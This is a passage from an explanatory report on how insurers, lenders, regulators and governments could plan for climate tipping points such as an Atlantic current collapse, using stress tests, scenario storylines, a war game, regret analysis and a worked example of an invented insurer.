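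If the group bears 20% of insured losses, its long-term average, that buffer would cover a world loss of about $365 billion, more than Swiss Re's estimate of $320 billion for a one-in-ten-year loss. In a very bad year the group's share would probably be higher, because reinsurance pays for the upper part of losses, and at 30% the buffer would cover only about $240 billion. Once the buffer ran out, the reinsurers would start to use their capital, which S&P considers strong enough for industry losses of more than $300 billion. Insurers also fail differently from the banks of 2008, because a property insurer pays claims over months or years, while the banks' lenders could demand their money back within days.

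But the memo's main concern is what happens to borrowers and lenders after insurers have protected themselves, rather than whether insurers will fail. Borrowers and lenders can be harmed even when reinsurers are financially strong, and reinsurers are strong partly because they are free to leave a market. S&P's figures therefore address only part of the memo's argument.

Whether insurers' withdrawal could cause a banking crisis depends on how many homes lose cover. A hypothetical bank might have £100 billion of mortgages and £5 billion of capital. If 3% of its loans were on homes that lost their insurance, half of those borrowers defaulted, and the bank lost 40% of each defaulted loan, it would lose £600 million. That is 12% of its capital, a serious loss but one it could survive. At the same default and loss rates, about a quarter of its loans would have to be on such homes to use up its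 capital. A small lender on one exposed coast could reach that point, but a national bank probably could not.

In 2008, house prices fell across the whole United States, and investors did not know which banks held the bad loans. Flood and fire risks are more local, and a lender can look up the address of every house. A closer parallel to 2008 would require many insurers to withdraw from many places at once. This could happen because many insurers share a few models and much of the world's reinsurance renews on 1 January. If new measurements convinced the modellers that an ice sheet or ocean current had tipped, insurers across a continent could raise their prices or leave at the same renewal.

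### Investments that nobody can reprice

Unlike property insurers, life insurers and pension funds owe pensions for decades, so they buy long-dated investments to match, such as 25-year bonds, loans to ports and power networks, and mortgages on offices. The interest rate on such a loan is usually fixed on the first day.

Suppose a life insurer makes a 25-year loan to a port owner and expects a 0.2% chance of default each year, or about 5% over the life of the loan. If rising seas and higher insurance premiums increase the yearly chance to 0.5%, the chance over the life of the loan rises to about 12%. A property insurer facing the same change would charge more at the next renewal, but the life insurer has to accept the original interest rate until the loan ends.

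The lender could try to sell the loan, but the buyer would want compensation for the extra risk. If investors raise the yield they require from 5% to 6%, a 25-year bond that pays everything at maturity immediately loses 21% of its value, while a one-year bond loses less than 1%. A life insurer that can hold the bond to maturity may avoid the loss if the borrower pays, but a pension fund that needs cash sooner may have to sell at the lower price.

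Most such investors spread their money across many countries and industries, which limits their losses from damage to any one coast. A life insurer with a few hundred large loans to ports, utilities and property owners is less diversified than a share index and may find those loans hard to sell.

An insurance group that stops covering a town can lose money on its own investments there. If its property arm withdraws, the group might avoid £5 million of expected claims. But if its life arm holds £60 million of mortgages in the town and the withdrawal lowers their value by 10%, the group loses £6 million, which is more than it saved. It would notice only if the two arms compared their exposure by location, and Inside Track's memo says the industry pays too little attention to risks that cross its internal divisions.

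The memo warns that any pension fund that owns shares in insurers and looks more than five or ten years ahead should question how the industry is protecting its capital. Pension funds also take on disaster risk directly by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds typically last about three years. If the odds worsen, a fund can stop buying them, much as a property insurer can stop renewing policies, but it has no such option with a 25-year loan to a port.

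## Planning for scenarios without agreed probabilities

Insurers and lenders will have to make many decisions before scientists agree on the chance of an AMOC collapse. Some organisations have begun to plan for a collapse anyway. Financial supervisors could require a whole industry to do so, but so far they have not.

### What supervisors require

The Bank of England ran its first climate stress test of large British banks and insurers in 2021 and published the results in May 2022. In the harshest of its three 30-year scenarios, governments adopt no new climate policies and warming reaches 3.3 °C. To fit this into 30 years, the Bank brought forward damage that might otherwise come between 2050 and 2080. Property insurers estimated that their average yearly losses in this scenario would rise by about 50% in Britain and 70% in the United States. About 7% of British households might have to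 go without insurance.

A 50% rise over 30 years is only about 1.4% a year, which an insurer can pass on to policyholders at each renewal. The Bank based its scenarios on the NGFS scenarios, which omit tipping points, so the exercise tested insurers against gradual change, the kind they handle best. The Bank also said in advance that it would not use the results to set capital requirements.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, updated its climate expectations in December 2025. It expects each firm to identify its material climate risks, choose scenarios that suit its decisions and understand what its models leave out. From January 2027, European Union law will require insurers with material climate exposure to analyse at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2 °C and one with warming well above it. EIOPA, the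 EU's insurance authority, recommended a similar pair in 2021. Neither the PRA nor the EU requires a tipping scenario, and a European insurer could use a smooth rise to 3 °C as its high-warming scenario.

Other British authorities go further for long-lived projects. *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK* (Arnell, 2025) cites guidance from several agencies, including the nuclear regulator, that recommends considering a "credible maximum" scenario for some investments. A life insurer making a 25-year loan to a port has a similar reason to consider one.

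### A fall of 15–20% in world output

The Climate Financial Risk Forum, an industry group convened by the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, writes voluntary guidance for financial firms. Its *Developing an approach to nature risk in Financial Services* (2025) sets out a method for building a severe but plausible scenario in which damage to climate and nature shrinks world output by, for example, 15–20% over five years.

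A 15% contraction over five years is equivalent to output falling by 3.2% every year. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the contraction would be roughly like five such years in a row with no recovery. If the 15–20% instead meant a loss compared with an economy growing by 3% a year, output would end the five years only 1.5–7% below where it started. A bank that adopts the scenario has to decide which interpretation to use, because borrowers' incomes would fall much further under the first.

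The handbook describes two ways to add such shocks to a scenario. In the top-down approach, a firm takes an existing climate scenario and adjusts growth, productivity and inflation using published research on the effects of environmental damage. It can also add a specific event, such as Amazon dieback, as a storyline. In the bottom-up approach, the firm examines the sites and suppliers of its largest customers to identify which of them the event would harm. Both approaches depend heavily on expert judgement.

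Better-understood risks can easily dominate such an exercise. In one example from the handbook, Barclays tested mining and power companies against six scenarios over five years and estimated earnings losses of about 25% for the miners and about 10% for the power companies. Most of the miners' loss came from the shift to a cleaner economy.

The forum favours high damage estimates and argues that firms should stop treating tipping points as low-likelihood events, because their likelihood is rising and very uncertain. Sandy Trust, who led the actuaries' reports on planetary solvency, chaired the group that wrote the handbook. The 15–20% figure is therefore useful for testing a balance sheet, but it is not independent support for the actuaries' much larger figure.

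Climate scientists are also moving away from the phrase "low-likelihood". The *Glossary of terms, and guidance* (2026) proposes "high-impact climate possibilities" for severe changes whose probability is hard to quantify. The new term is more accurate for an AMOC collapse, since nobody can show that a collapse is unlikely, but it gives a risk committee less help in deciding which risks to prioritise.

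### Worst cases for Britain

Nigel Arnell of the University of Reading and his colleagues built scenarios for planning without agreed probabilities. They started from physical causes that could push Britain's climate outside the standard projections, and used observations, climate models and theory to work out what effects each might have. They assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, but gave each one a written storyline and illustrative numbers that an analyst can put into a model of crops, rivers or insured losses.

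A 2026 study in *Environmental Research Letters* compared five storylines with the 3–4 °C of global warming that current British policy uses for planning. *AMOC collapse is a nightmare for the United Kingdom* (ten Brinke, 2026) summarises the results.

| Storyline | Main effects in Britain |
|---|---|
| Rapid cuts in aerosol pollution, with fast warming by 2050 | More extreme heat, drought and wildfire; higher rivers in winter and lower in summer |
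| Global warming well above 4 °C by 2100 | As above |
| Major volcanic eruptions | Five cooler, drier years, with more cold extremes and a shorter growing season |
| Very fast Arctic warming | Smaller rises in winter temperature and rainfall, and weaker winds |
| Collapse of North Atlantic currents | Up to 6 °C colder, with far more severe cold and drier summers |

The last storyline affects Britain most. It has two versions, one for the AMOC and a milder one for the subpolar gyre, a circular current south of Greenland. In the AMOC version, the shutdown begins in 2030. Winter rainfall increases in the north and decreases in the south. Farms have a shorter growing season and more frost and drought, and demand for winter heating rises substantially across the country.

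The cooling storyline also changes temperatures in the opposite direction from what the plans assume. A water company can prepare for the first two storylines by adding a safety margin to its existing projections, because they bring more of what it already expects. Adding another degree of warming to a plan offers no protection against a 6 °C cooling. It could even increase the damage if the company buried its pipes less deeply because it expected milder winters.

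Cold could also bring floods. The UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Worst case climate change scenarios will support flood drought planning* (2026) explains that more snow would fall after a collapse and that rivers would rise when it melted. An insurer that tested only for frozen pipes would miss the later flood claims.

A second set of scenarios covers single months and seasons. The University of Reading's *UK's worst case climate risks laid bare for lawmakers* describes wet months with 2.5–3 times the average rainfall and windy months with wind speeds 60–80% above average. An insurer can run such a month through its catastrophe model without first making an assumption about the AMOC.

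The 2030 start date is much harder to defend than the pattern of effects, and is mainly useful for testing how a country would cope with little warning.

### A war game about a cold winter

In September and October 2026, officials, defence experts and aid workers played through a similar event. The Strategic Climate Risks Initiative, a British think tank, organised the exercise with the University of Exeter and University College London. They held sessions in London, Vienna, Helsinki and Reykjavik for about 100 people, and another in Washington for security experts from outside government.

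The players started in 2031, with warming already above 1.5 °C. *End game* (Montague, 2026) describes how an extreme winter then disrupts Europe and scientists soon trace it to a dramatic change in the AMOC. The Guardian's report, quoted at length in a hostile blog post (Pirate's Cove, *Experts Wargamed AMOC, Surprisingly Find Doom*, 2026), adds that the cold of 2030–31 stops transport, ruins winter crops and causes many deaths. The players also had to deal with a 30% weakening of the circulation by 2050. In Vienna, the Austrian Red Cross considered how it would respond if its 80,000 volunteers were too busy with their own problems to help others.

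Laybourn, Cox and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Gaming Overshoot* that the greatest danger was to governments' ability to act. Emergency spending, disputes between countries and falling public trust left them less able to cut emissions just when faster cuts might have prevented a shutdown. Extreme cold could also confuse a public that expects climate change to bring heat. Players found many measures worth taking whether or not a shutdown happens, such as insulating homes and connecting power grids, but struggled to think of any large enough to prevent one. It was also unclear which institution should be responsible for a risk of this size.

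Players responded to a chain of events that the organisers had written, so the finding that one crisis leads to another partly reflects the script. The game cannot show how likely the winter is or what it would cost. Laybourn (2026) describes the scenario as a plausible worst case, meant less to study the AMOC than to find out what governments need in order to cope with warming above 1.5 °C.

The quick diagnosis is the least realistic part of the game. One freezing winter would not show whether the AMOC had changed, so ministers might not know for several years whether the cold was chance variation or a lasting change in climate. A game in which scientists disagreed throughout would test the harder decision of how much to spend before anyone knows.

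### Who is responsible in Iceland

Iceland has at least settled who should deal with the risk of AMOC collapse, which its government referred to the national security council in 2025, according to Niranjan (2026) in *100 experts wargamed the collapse of a vital Atlantic current*. Gunnarsson (2026) says in *Iceland and the AMOC* that few governments have formally treated the collapse as a security threat, and that Iceland has also called it an existential threat.

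This gives ministries a reason to work together on food, energy and transport, whereas a climate ministry alone might only have commissioned research. But Iceland, with 400,000 people, has almost no influence on global emissions. Gunnarsson compares it to the small island states, which won the 1.5 °C target in 2015 but remain in danger. He wants Iceland to lead research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, and *Gaming Overshoot* also recommends studying and governing that technology. Using it would carry risks for every country, so one country's security designation is not a sufficient basis for deciding whether to use it.

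Gunnarsson supports his case with a 25–70% chance of collapse across emissions scenarios. Those figures are shares of model runs, but Iceland did not need a probability to justify its decision. Assigning responsibility and studying the effects cost little, so both would be reasonable even if the chance were far lower.

### Working backwards from failure

A reverse stress test begins with the failure of a firm or plan and works back to events that could cause it. In an ordinary stress test, a bank might check whether it would survive a 15% fall in output. With a reverse test, it might find that it would fail if 25% of its mortgages lost insurance cover, and then look for ways that could happen. Managers do not need a probability to start, and they may find a weakness that no standard scenario would have exposed.

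Reverse stress testing gives managers an incentive to choose a route to failure so extreme that everyone dismisses it. Regulators can guard against this by asking for the mildest combination of events that would cause failure. A reverse test also does not show whether the failure will happen, and readers may mistake the assumed endpoint for a forecast, as many did with the actuaries' 50% fall in GDP.

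Storylines help with the middle of the test because they connect a physical cause to events in particular places. A storyline led the Austrian Red Cross to ask what its volunteers would be doing, which a table of average temperatures would not have done. Storylines also keep the parts of a scenario consistent, so an analyst does not combine a collapsed AMOC with the mild winters of a standard warming scenario.

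Vivid stories can also distort judgement, because people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail, even though every added detail makes the exact story less likely. A firm that rehearses a single winter scenario may also prepare too narrowly. Using several storylines with different causes reduces this problem, and Arnell and colleagues' set usefully includes both heat and cold.

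### Choosing by regret

A government might be deciding how far to prepare homes and power networks for severe cold. It can wait, take modest measures such as insulation, or rebuild the networks. The invented figures below give the total cost of each choice in billions of pounds, including the damage that still occurs.

| Choice | Little change in the AMOC | 30% weaker | Collapse | Largest regret |
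|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Modest measures | 2 | 10 | 65 | 15 |
| Rebuild the networks | 40 | 42 | 50 | 40 |

Regret is how much more a choice costs in a given future than the best choice would have. If the AMOC collapses, modest measures cost £65 billion and rebuilding costs £50 billion, so the regret from modest measures is £15 billion. That is the largest regret from modest measures in any column, and it is lower than the largest regret from waiting or rebuilding. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret therefore takes the modest measures. One that cares only about the worst outcome would rebuild, because £50 billion is the lowest figure in the collapse column.

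The regret rule doesn't use what people know about likelihood. Its result also depends on which futures are listed, so whoever writes the scenarios can decide it. Suppose someone adds a collapse with worldwide harvest failures, in which waiting costs £400 billion, modest measures £300 billion and rebuilding £150 billion. The largest regret from modest measures rises to £150 billion and the rule now favours rebuilding, even though there is no new evidence about the ocean.

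A break-even calculation is often more useful. With only the first and third futures in the table, modest measures cost £2 billion more than waiting if nothing happens and save £35 billion in a collapse. On average, they are worth taking if the chance of collapse is above about 5%. Rebuilding is better than modest measures only if the chance is above about 72%. Advisers who put the chance anywhere between 10% and 60% can therefore agree on modest measures without agreeing on the probability. The calculation is less helpful when the break-even point falls in the middle of the range they disagree about, or when the loss is so large that an average is a poor guide.

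### Warning signals and false alarms

Planners can also postpone the expensive choice and decide in advance what evidence would prompt it, as the Environment Agency did for the Thames. This works if the signal is reliable and comes early enough. Broeders and Mongelli distinguish a society's reaction time (how quickly it responds to a scientific warning) from its intervention time, during which action can still prevent the outcome. For the AMOC, the time for prevention may run out before instruments show that the circulation has tipped, although there could still be decades to insulate homes and move crops.

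False alarms are a serious problem when an event is rare. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of the years when a collapse begins, but also in 5% of all other years. If the true chance of a collapse beginning is 0.2% a year, only about 3% of alarms are genuine. If it is 1% a year, about 14% are genuine. A cheap or reversible response can make sense at those odds, but closing a business or evacuating a coast almost never would.

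Requiring two independent signals before acting can make a false alarm less likely, but it lengthens the delay. The plan should also set out the response in advance and specify who must act, because managers under pressure will find reasons to doubt an inconvenient measurement.

### When extra capital helps

Supervisors usually respond to a larger risk by requiring more capital, which is often expensive when the risk is slow and economy-wide. If investors want a 10% return and safe bonds pay 4%, each £100 million of extra capital costs an insurer about £6 million a year to hold. Holding it for 40 years before the loss occurs would cost £240 million, and customers would pay most of that through higher premiums. Some would give up their cover, leaving households and the state to bear more of the loss.

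Capital is also less dependable during an economy-wide crisis. The investments behind it may lose value just as claims arrive, and insurers may all try to raise more from the same investors at once. The Bank of England says capital rules can address the consequences of climate change but not its causes. Holding money as capital also can't stop a coast from flooding, whereas spending it on a sea wall might.

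The case for extra capital is much stronger when a loss could arrive before the firm has time to adjust. A property insurer cannot reprice mid-winter. A life insurer with 25-year loans may need a buffer now, although shorter loans could reduce the risk more cheaply. Extra capital can also cover errors in the models used to set the existing requirement, as long as the supervisor states how much it is adding for this reason.

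### Two frozen winters for an invented insurer

The insurer of 100,000 British homes from the previous section shows how these methods can be used together. The example uses illustrative numbers and leaves out premium income and ordinary claims. The insurer has £150 million of capital, and reinsurance covers the part of its yearly losses between £50 million and £300 million. Its failure point is £40 million of capital, because the regulator would stop it selling policies if its capital fell below that level.

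The insurer would fail in a single year only if claims reached £360 million. A burst pipe costs £12,000 to repair, including a 20% increase because plumbers and builders are scarce, so burst pipes would have to flood 30,000 homes. A series of milder events could also cause failure, even if managers could reasonably dismiss flooding on that scale as far-fetched.

The chain begins with an abrupt cooling of the North Atlantic and a week of −19 °C. With the power on, pipes burst in 8% of homes, at a cost of £96 million. If half the homes lose power for several days, pipes burst in 30% of the homes without power, which brings the total to 19,000 homes and £228 million. When the snow melts, rivers flood another 2,000 homes at £45,000 each, adding £90 million. Of the £318 million, the insurer pays £68 million and survives with £82 million of capital.

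At the next renewal, worried reinsurers agree to pay only for losses above £100 million. Another freeze then occurs, this time without a flood. The insurer has to pay the first £100 million itself and fails, even though total losses are smaller than in the winter it survived.

The insurer next checks its records to see where the losses are concentrated, and finds that 30,000 homes with pipes in unheated lofts account for 12,000 of the 19,000 bursts. It could insulate those pipes and fit valves that shut off the water for £150 per home, or £4.5 million in total, which would halve the bursts in those homes. It could also pay £2 million a year for two-year reinsurance, so that the terms cannot change after one bad winter.

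| £ million | No action | Protected pipes | Two-year reinsurance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the first winter | 318 | 246 | 318 | 246 |
| Capital after the first winter | 82 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Claims in the second winter | 228 | 156 | 228 | 156 |
| Capital after the second winter | −18 | 0 | 32 | 50 |

Only the two measures together keep capital above £40 million. The insurer could reach the same minimum without either measure by holding another £58 million of capital, at a cost of about £3.5 million a year.

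Protecting pipes would save society money even if the frozen winters never came, but the insurer could still lose money on it. If 0.5% of the 30,000 homes have a burst pipe in an ordinary year, at £10,000 each, halving the number of bursts saves £750,000 a year and repays the £4.5 million cost in six years. But if a fifth of these customers switch insurer each year, the firm keeps only about £3.75 million of the savings over time, and its rivals get the rest. The resulting £750,000 loss is small for protection against the frozen winters, but enough to explain why few insurers do the work. Sharing the cost with homeowners would cover the shortfall.

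The reinsurance is harder to justify by this scenario alone. If avoiding failure is worth £100 million, the chance of the two winters would have to exceed 2% a year for the cover to be worth buying. But the cover would also pay out after two bad years of ordinary floods or storms, and the insurer can estimate those odds with its existing models.

Costlier steps can wait for evidence. The insurer might adopt these triggers:

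| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Reinsurers start to exclude freeze damage | Raise £30 million of capital and charge more for homes with unprotected pipes |
| The AMOC's five-year average flow falls below 13 Sv, and separate measurements of deep currents agree | Raise another £30 million and pay to protect pipes in all homes |
| Forecasters expect −15 °C in southern England about once in ten years | Stop selling new policies where the power supply is unreliable in extreme cold |

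The second trigger uses a five-year average to avoid false alarms from temporary dips like that of 2009–10, but the average responds late. If the flow fell from 16 Sv by 1 Sv a year, it would reach 13 Sv in three years, while the five-year average would take five. Two frozen winters could fall within that delay, so the insurer would need to protect the pipes and buy the two-year reinsurance before the signal appeared.
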